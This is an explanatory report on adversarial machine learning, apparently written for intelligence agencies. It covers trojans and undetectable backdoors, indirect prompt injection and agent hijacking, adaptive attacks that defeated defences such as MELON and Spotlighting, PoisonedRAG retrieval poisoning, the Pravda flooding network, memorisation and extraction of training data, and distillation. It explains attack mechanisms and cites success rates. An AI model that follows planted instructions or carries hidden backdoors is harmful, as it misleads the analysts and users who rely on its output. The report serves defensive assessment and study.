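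Repairs of language models mostly failed. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, which overstates its success because clean models automatically got full marks for the first part of the formula. The published averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean, so a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. After the best entry's repairs, the triggers still worked in 66% of attempts, down from roughly 80%, judging by the scores.

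Another entry cut the attack success rate to about 41%, but the models' average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan without damaging a model remains unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. If an agency has good reason to distrust a language model, replacing it seems safer than repairing it.

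### Weaknesses that nobody planted

TrojAI's detectors often flagged models that the testers knew were clean. Some of these alarms pointed to real weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. If nearly all the cows in a model's training pictures stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An adversary who discovers this can use grass as a trigger, even though nobody planted a backdoor.

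Natural trojans are hard to distinguish from planted ones by the model's behavior. The Purdue team notes that even for ordinary object detectors, some patches change the answer more than half the time, so the team looked inside the network instead. Suppose two men, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses. If a patch makes the model mistake Alex for Brian by imitating Brian's nose, it uses a difference needed to tell the men apart, and the team treats it as natural. A planted trigger is more likely to work through features that have little to do with either man. This check improved the accuracy of three existing trojan detectors by 2% to 41%.

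The testers also looked for natural weaknesses in a model that classifies satellite images. Its performance on military facilities differed significantly in pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. It also made significantly fewer errors on these facilities in map zones between about 30 and 60 degrees east, a band that includes much of the Middle East. If that pattern is real, a country outside the band could hide a base more easily without tampering with the model.

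Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is exploratory. The testers searched many time windows and map zones and reported the largest differences, which exaggerates them somewhat. Their measure also shows how unlikely a difference is to be due to chance but indicates little about its size, since even a tiny difference can be highly statistically significant with enough pictures.

Whether a natural trojan should count as a backdoor depends on the decision being made. An official deciding whether to use the model has the same problem with either, because an adversary can cause an error on demand. An official deciding whether to drop the supplier needs to know if the weakness was deliberate, and a detector that only finds a working trigger can't show that. The remedy may also differ. More varied training pictures should weaken a model's learned link between cows and grass, but if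 the supplier planted the trigger, the agency would have to suspect everything else the supplier delivered.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can plant certain backdoors that no efficient test will find, if some widely used cryptographic assumptions hold.

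One backdoor construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a hidden check to the model so that it gives the trainer's chosen answer when an input contains a valid signature. The trainer can write a signature into an input with tiny changes. An inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers will almost never find one that sets off the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature.

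An inspector who can open the model might notice the part that checks signatures. TrojAI left out backdoors in a model's design for a similar reason, since a buyer can compare the design with published ones. But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for a narrower class of models, which combine randomly generated features. The trainer can plant a backdoor in such a model by tampering with the random numbers, and even an inspector with every parameter and all the training data can't efficiently tell it from a model without a backdoor.

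TrojAI's high scores are consistent with these proofs. The testers planted trojans mostly by known methods, in deep networks that the stronger result doesn't cover, and the detectors found the traces those methods leave. The scores are good evidence that an agency can catch an attacker who uses a published method on a familiar type of model, but a model that passes the scan may still contain a backdoor designed to leave no trace.

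The alternative is to treat every outside model as if it might have a backdoor and repair it without looking for one. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser as evidence that this could avoid some of the difficulty of perfect detection. However, it would reduce accuracy somewhat even on clean models, and the leaderboard results suggest that it doesn't yet work well for language models.

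## Hostile text in the documents a language model reads

Even a language model without a backdoor can write a false summary, because its output depends on the documents that the platform copies into its input. Anyone who can publish a web page or send an email may be able to get text into those documents without breaking into any system.

Suppose an intelligence office asks its platform every morning whether a foreign port is handling military cargo. The platform retrieves news articles, shipping notices and social media posts, and a language model uses them to write a paragraph for the analysts. The country that owns the port is unloading missiles there and wants the paragraph to mention only grain.

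The country could hide an instruction in a local shipping page, telling automated readers to leave out military cargo. This is prompt injection, called indirect because the attacker never types anything into the office's system. The country could also use retrieval poisoning, publishing five articles that claim the navy's berths are shut for dredging and wording them so that the software retrieves them for this question. Or it could put the dredging story on hundreds of sites, so that the summary presents it as widely reported.

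Injection succeeds only if the model does something the office didn't ask for. Even a model that ignored every injected instruction would not protect the office from planted articles and flooding. These can succeed when the model works properly, because an accurate summary of false articles repeats their false claims.

### Why a model can follow an instruction in a document

Older websites often built database commands by inserting whatever a visitor typed. A visitor who typed part of a command where the site expected a name could make the database reveal or change its records. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

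Language models don't separate instructions from data. The platform joins its standing instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved pages into one sequence of text, and the model predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection may never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be. Developers can label the retrieved pages as data, or train the model to prioritize its owner's instructions. These measures make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but they don't create a boundary between instructions and data.

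He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. He advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

His argument is about how current models work, and he presents its conclusion as probable, not proven. The argument doesn't show how small the risk can become, which has to be tested.

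### Tests on agents

Injection is most dangerous in agents, because they can act as well as write. In agent hijacking, planted text makes an agent take a harmful action, such as sending files to a stranger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested this in January 2025 and described the results in its *Technical Blog*. The test used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, and an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

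The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the simulated tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The agent's resistance to existing attacks was therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with an adversary who studied it.

CAISI also looked at five harmful actions separately. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average when tried once, and 80% when each was repeated 25 times. If every action had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, 25 tries would almost never all fail. Some actions must therefore have been much harder to cause than others, so an agency needs results for the actions it fears most.

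A much larger test followed on models from late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with CAISI, the UK institute and several AI companies. Each participant controlled part of one email, file or web page that an agent would read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary, which is close to what the port's owner wants.

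The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

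The 0.5% rate is the share of all attempts that worked, including clumsy ones by beginners, so it doesn't mean that one hostile page in 200 would hijack an agent. The participants also had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They saw the conversation that led up to the attack, knew which action they had to cause, and could watch the agent respond before trying again. The port's owner, for example, would never see the office's summary. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, in which neither side gets a second turn.

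An adversary can get around some of these limits by practising on a public model. After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, so an adversary who doesn't know which model the office uses would do best to practise on the most resistant one available. One template needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that the models share a weakness.

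Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On the rerun attacks, Kimi K2 failed 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without, so reasoning may help a little. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An agency choosing a model now would need results from these later rounds, because the published rates describe older models.

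### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have published many defences against prompt injection, and often report near-zero success rates for attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get around a model's safeguards. Most of the original tests had used a fixed list of old attacks, or automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested.

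Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind. In one method, a program tries a set of attack texts, scores how close each came to working, has a language model rewrite the best ones, and repeats. The table gives results for defences against injection.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
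| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen the text with a separate detection model | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens the text in the same way | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

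Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The detection models failed largely because a good injection can look like ordinary office text. One that succeeded looked like a company policy on rescheduling meetings. A filter strict enough to catch such text would also block many harmless documents.

MELON, which the researchers tested on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, runs the model a second time and tells it only to summarise the material the agent has gathered. If the model still tries to take the same action as in the first run, the material probably contains an instruction. Attackers who knew this wrote text that told the model to ignore the planted instruction whenever it was only summarising.

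More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. Together they succeeded every time on a selected set of tasks, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people, since only one of them had to succeed on each task, but it shows that a defence can withstand the automated search and still fail against people.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had a lot of computing power, and their automated search could see the detection models' confidence scores. A foreign government attacking a classified platform would not see those scores, though it could practice on a copy if the agency used a public filter. The researchers still think filters are worth having because they stop careless attacks. Their results are a reason to doubt any supplier that presents a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test as proof of security.

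### Planted documents

Retrieval software usually converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. If f(Q) is the embedding of question Q and g(T) is the embedding of passage T, a common score for the match is

score(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The software passes the highest-scoring passages to the model.

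A planted passage therefore has to score well and also lead the model to the false answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) wrote passages in two parts to do this. The first part repeated the expected question, which raised the score. The second was a short false account, written by GPT-4, that supported the chosen answer. When the question was who runs OpenAI, for example, the account described Tim Cook leaving Apple to take the job.

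For each of 100 questions with short factual answers, the researchers added five such passages to a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia, without using any knowledge of the retrieval software. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 each gave the false answer 97% of the time. On a collection of 8.8 million web texts, the rates were 91% for PaLM 2 and 92% for GPT-4. Both parts of the passage mattered. On the Wikipedia collection, PaLM 2 gave the false answer only 3% of the time when the passages contained just the question, and 69% when they contained just the false account.

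Passages that openly instructed the model to give the false answer worked 62% of the time in the same test, less often than plain false statements. False statements are also harder to filter out, because a false report about a port contains nothing that looks like an attack.

However, the experiment's conditions favored the attacker. The software retrieved five passages for each question, and the researchers had planted five. On average, 96% of the text given to the model in the Wikipedia test was false, so the model rarely had much accurate text to compare it with. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that the attack works only when the retrieved passages include more planted ones than correct ones.

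Some of Zou and colleagues' figures seem to conflict with this claim. On the web collection, false accounts without the question made up only 36% of the retrieved passages but produced the false answer 57% of the time. But these are averages over 100 questions, and the successes may have come mainly from questions where the false passages were in the majority. Either way, the port's owner would probably need more articles if the platform retrieved 50 passages from varied sources. The owner would also have to guess the wording of the analysts' question, which the researchers knew.

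The adversary must also get its text into the collection. That is easy if the platform searches the open web. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An agency's internal files are harder to reach, though an insider could add a hostile one. Ukraine's digital ministry has warned that a fabricated file in an organisation's internal documents can affect later answers, according to PSM's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою*.

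### Flooding and the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of flooding is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Few people read them. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested in February 2025 that the sites were meant for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The articles might enter a model's training data, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web.

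A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the stories in about 34% of answers, refuted them in 48% and gave no answer in 18%, according to a copy of the audit in the AI Incident Database.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this picture. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland to collect 416 answers. Only 5% supported the disinformation. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but used them to support a false claim in only four. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones, and counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation.

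All 34 citations came in answers to very specific questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories that only Pravda sites had described in detail. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots used what was available because reliable sources contained little on these subjects, a gap known as a data void. The researchers found little evidence that the network had influenced answers more generally.

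The two explanations overlap, though, because an adversary can look for data voids and fill them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may also create a void on purpose. Their evidence is reassuring for a member of the public with a broad question about the war, but less so for an intelligence office, which often asks about obscure places. If only one local newspaper covers the port, a handful of false articles could outnumber the accurate ones.

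A later test of such subjects had much worse results. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI chose subjects with little mainstream coverage and counted contested claims as well as false ones. Both its figure and the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found can therefore be correct, and neither gives the rate for an ordinary question.

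The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The 31% may matter most to an analyst, who can't discount claims from a hostile source without knowing where they came from.

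Language also makes a large difference. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, studied 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election, for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the vote, so the researchers attribute these citations mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. An office that searches in Russian should expect more of this material than one that searches in English, though a citation doesn't show that the answer repeated a false claim.

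Publishing more articles doesn't guarantee more citations. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that the network's German site has published over 800,000 articles since 2023, yet chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries by the broadcaster NDR. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. That estimate depends on several survey figures and search trends, and an error in any of them would change it.

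The evidence that Russian operations try to influence AI systems is stronger than the evidence that they succeed. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* describes Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from another Russian operation, the Social Design Agency. One plan called for more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. But these quotas are only targets, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

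### Vetting sources

The simplest protection against flooding is a list of sites for the retrieval software to ignore. GDI proposes such a list, and the developers of TildeOpen, a European language model, exclude the Pravda network from their training data. A list works well against known sites, but the port's owner can register new ones or get its story into a respectable newspaper.

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured this weakness. Trained reviewers read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of these documents because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model did better, with an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines the share of propaganda a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, so a detector with this score might find 73 of 100 such documents and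 wrongly flag another 27. Smaller models often flagged documents that merely discussed a narrative.

An agency can also check where a report came from before counting it as confirmation. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that the Pravda sites mostly copy other outlets, including state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. If 150 sites repeat one post about dredging, the office's summary should present them as one source. Software can group near-identical articles fairly easily, but it may miss a copy that a language model has reworded.

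Strict vetting can keep useful information from the office's analysts. Hostile state media sometimes carry the only public report of an event, and analysts may need to know what a government is claiming even when the claim is false. Labelling such sources would often be more useful than deleting them.

### Separating privileges and limiting tools

David C recommends concentrating on controls outside the model, because the model may follow a planted instruction. He endorses the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A model that reads public web pages would then be unable to open classified files or send email, so it could not leak anything secret if it were hijacked.

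Agencies buy these platforms largely to join public and secret data, which makes it difficult to keep the two apart. One compromise is to have a model with no tools read the web pages and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the ship's name, the date and the type of cargo. Ordinary software checks that each entry has the right format, and only the form goes to the part of the platform that holds secret data. This keeps instructions out of a date field but doesn't prevent false dates, and the office loses any detail that doesn't fit the form.

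Limiting a model's tools reduces the damage further. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can. An agent that only needs to read a database should not be able to change it, and fixed rules can restrict whom it may email. He also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may show up in the logs. However, Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complex for users to check effectively.

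These controls protect the agency's files and systems much better than they protect the summary. The port's owner needs only one misleading paragraph in the summary, which the model can write without sending an email or opening a secret file. To catch the error, the office would need evidence that the owner can't change by publishing text, such as a recent satellite picture of the berths.

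## What a model reveals about its data and its weaknesses

An adversary can learn secrets from a model's answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Neal Ziring, technical director of the Cybersecurity Directorate at the US National Security Agency (NSA). He warned that an attacker might query an agency's model "in a mathematically guided fashion" to extract facts about the model, its behaviour or its training data.

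Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Suppose an agency trains a model to detect launchers, using satellite pictures and photographs an informant took inside a foreign base. If the country that owns the base has photographs from several officers' phones, and can show that one officer's pictures were in the training data, it has probably found the informant.

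Model inversion reconstructs what the training data looked like. If an agency trained a model on satellite images of another country's launchers, a reconstructed image might reveal how much detail the satellites can see, or from what angle, and that country could then hide its launchers differently.

Memorised output is training material that a generative model reproduces almost exactly. This mainly concerns language models and image generators, because a detector outputs only labels and scores. If the agency trained a language model on the informant's reports, the model might repeat a sentence that only one officer could have written.

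In model copying, the attacker trains a second model to give the same answers as the first. The copy may reveal nothing about the informant, but the country can privately test covers on it to find which ones the detector misses.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

A model often gives a higher score to a record from its training data than to a similar new one, because training fitted its parameters to that record. But some new records also score high because they are easy to predict, so an attacker trying to identify training records needs a baseline to compare scores against.

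Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set out such a comparison for measuring memorisation in language models. The tester collects N control passages that resemble the suspected one but cannot have been in the training data, for example because people wrote them after training ended. The score of each passage is based on the probability that the model would generate it. Then

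p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspected passage) / (N + 1).

If the suspected passage scores higher than all 99 controls, the p-value is 1/100. If the passage had not been in the training data and the controls were comparable, a p-value this low would occur at most 1% of the time.

That guarantee applies to one passage at a time. If a security service tested 1,000 memos this way, none of them from the training data, it could expect up to ten false alarms. A negative result doesn't show that a memo was absent from the training data, because a model can train on a passage without memorising it.

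Kegelmeyer cites research in which outliers, or unusual records, were the most vulnerable to privacy attacks. An agency's most sensitive record may well be an outlier, such as its only photograph of a new launcher. An attacker who can add training data can increase the risk by adding pictures of other things, which makes the launcher stand out more. Because these pictures are correctly labelled, checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

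### Explanation and secrecy in a friend-or-foe system

In Kegelmeyer's face recognition example, inversion worked because the system displayed its scores.

Kegelmeyer applies the same reasoning to his friend-or-foe system. If it displays scores of 0.7 for "enemy tank", 0.1 for "enemy truck", 0.05 for each friendly class and zero for "school bus", an attacker can use them to recover sensitive training images of enemy vehicles. He writes that displaying only the label "enemy tank" protects those images. But the system could display the same label when the scores are 0.4 for the tank and 0.2 for the school bus, and an officer about to order a strike would want to know that.

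Kegelmeyer reports no test of how well revealing only the label protects the images, and the protection is probably incomplete. An attacker who sees only labels can still search for the point where the label changes, as in evasion. That should take more queries, so hiding the scores makes inversion harder.

The agency could also add the word "uncertain" whenever the top two scores are less than 0.3 apart. The gap is 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so only the second would carry the warning. An attacker would learn when the gap crosses 0.3, but that reveals much less than the exact scores. Alternatively, the agency could give the full scores only to cleared analysts, though this helps less when the system is mounted in a vehicle, which an enemy might capture and query at leisure.

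Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argues in the CSET article that developers should design explainability into a system from the start. Defenders could then trace what caused a wrong prediction. For example, a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction, might show that a detector recognises launchers by the sand around them. The developers could correct this before an adversary noticed it.

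Kegelmeyer objects that explanations both require and produce knowledge of the model, and that this knowledge also helps attackers. An adversary with the heat map would know to park its launchers on grass. Kegelmeyer adds that explainability has no accepted definition, so an agency that demands it from a supplier still has to specify what the software should show and to whom.

The friend-or-foe example shows that more explanation doesn't always make a system safer, but it doesn't justify hiding uncertainty from the analyst. Li and Kegelmeyer can both be right if the attackers don't see the explanations.

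### What language models memorise

A language model can memorise a passage without ever writing it out. Cooper and colleagues treat a passage as memorised if the model gives it a higher probability than ordinary predictability would explain. A passage's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the probability threshold for calling a 50-token passage from a book memorised was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A probability of 10⁻²¹ is equivalent to about 38% per token, which is high for a choice among many thousands of tokens. But a program generating a billion passages a second would need about 30,000 years, on average, to produce that passage once.

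Someone who has the model's parameters can directly calculate the probability the model assigns to a given text. A country that already has a copy of a secret report could therefore test whether the model memorised it, even if nobody could get the model to output it. An agency that trains an open-weight model on secret files should guard the resulting parameters as carefully as the files.

Studies that use short passages can overstate memorisation. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of comparable new passages. About 24% of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text.

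*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, averaged over particular models and datasets. At those rates, a model trained on a million of an agency's passages would memorise between 1,000 and 100,000 of them. Research reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that memorisation increases with the size of the model and with how often a text appears in the training data.

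Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, which is 4% of the book. These figures come from the best runs, and most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

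Developers have since replaced all four models, and a famous novel probably appears many times in their training data, so these figures are weak evidence about a report that an agency filed once. But agencies also repeat text, and staff may quote an informant's sentence in a dozen briefs, so removing duplicates before training should reduce the risk.

A safer choice is to leave secret files out of training and supply them through retrieval. The platform can then check each user's clearance before it copies a file into the model's input, which it can't do for text that the model has memorised.

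### Copying campaigns that developers alleged in 2026

In his 2017 essay, Kegelmeyer noted that outsiders can duplicate a publicly deployed model. They send it many inputs, record its answers and train a second model on them. AI developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

US developers accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

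Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
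| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals come from Anthropic's own records. In February it said that it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and infrastructure, and that industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases. This partly corroborates who was responsible, but not the totals.

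The US government has backed the general accusation. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It lists five of the seven companies Anthropic named and adds StepFun. Its summary refers only to "billions of tokens" and millions of requests, which is too vague to confirm Anthropic's figures. The agencies may also have relied partly on the developers' records.

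The advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later model.

China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations by late February (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, 2026). When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, replied that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusation was meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Anthropic later put SenseTime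 on its own list.

Tian's first point is true but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has its own interests, since it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. Computer Weekly points out that American developers are also accused of training on other people's work without permission. The evidence of large-scale copying seems fairly strong, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much it improved any Chinese model.

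Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used some of the exchanges mainly to serve customers rather than to train models, secretly passing customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought he was using Moonshot's model and submitted camera records about a person under surveillance. A request through DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database. If Anthropic's account is right, both users gave sensitive data to an American company without knowing it. Any agency that uses an outside model has reason to check which company receives its queries.

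Copying a launcher detector would probably take far fewer queries than copying the abilities of a general language model. But hardly anyone outside the agency can query the detector, while a commercial model is open to anyone with an account.

### Limits on queries and outputs

A query limit caps how many inputs each user can submit. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 would not have stopped the average account. Limits should work better on a classified platform, where each account belongs to a known employee. On a commercial service, a copier can also do without an account by buying logs of other people's conversations, a practice that Tom's Hardware notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

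Commercial providers therefore look for suspicious patterns as well. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the government advisory's signs of copying, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. The advisory suggests that providers limit the depth of reasoning for suspected copiers, or move them to a weaker model without telling them.

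If a provider secretly weakens its answers to accounts it suspects of copying its model, it could harm an agency whose platform summarises reports all night through a few accounts. The agency's traffic would look much like a copier's, and if the provider mistook the agency for one, officials would get worse analysis without any warning. The agency could ask for a contract that requires the provider to refuse suspicious requests openly rather than secretly weaken its answers.

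Providers also restrict what the model shows. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, because the full version is more useful for training a copy. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic claimed in October, based on its own early figures, that its safeguards cut the data copiers could collect by 90% to 99% and that its filters could block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. At that rate, an agency that sent a million harmless requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked. Its analysts would also see less of the reasoning behind an answer, which is the same conflict as in the friend-or-foe system.

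### Differential privacy

Query and output limits control access to a model but don't change what it has learned. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the model. The training procedure M includes random noise, so the same data could produce many different models. Let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and let S be any set of possible models. The procedure is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if

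P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S),

and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11. The limit is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

Suppose a security service thinks there is a 50% chance that one officer's photograph was used to train a differentially private model. Studying the model can raise its confidence to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, which is practically no protection. A supplier's claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little unless the supplier states ε.

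The guarantee also weakens when one person supplies several records. If the informant took 20 photographs, an ε of 0.1 per photograph becomes 2 for all 20, and the service could become 88% confident. The agency can avoid this by treating everything from one source as a single record, but the training then needs more noise.

In practice, the training program limits how far each record can move the parameters at every step, then adds noise. Many versions give a slightly weaker guarantee, in which a second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for exceeding the limit that ε sets.

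The noise lowers accuracy, and it tends to do so most for rare items. A standard way to publish a count with differential privacy is to add noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 10,000 trucks but is 70% of a count of 20 launchers. Training a model is more complicated, but the noise also tends to average out over many examples of trucks and to obscure what the model could learn from a few examples of launchers. The loss of accuracy depends on the model and the amount of data, so no single figure applies to every agency.

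Kegelmeyer advises agencies to use differential privacy if they can. However, rare objects, which may be what an agency most wants to detect, are both the most exposed to membership inference and the most likely to be lost in the added noise. Raising ε to 1 would cut the error in the launcher count to about 7%, but with the weaker protection described above.

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts that many records share. If thousands of training pictures show equally fine detail, inversion might still reveal the resolution of the agency's satellites. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent an adversary from copying the model, since that requires only the model's answers.

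## How likely these attacks are beside ordinary intrusion

A vulnerability is a way a system can fail, and a threat is someone able and willing to make it fail. Risk combines the likelihood of that failure with the harm it would do. If a certain netting hides launchers from a detector, the detector is vulnerable even if no army knows that the netting works. An army that knows this and has launchers to hide is a threat. The risk may still be small if the agency also watches the site by radar.

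Laboratory success rates measure vulnerability, but they don't show whether anyone is trying the attack on an agency or whether stealing a password would be easier.

### The argument for concern

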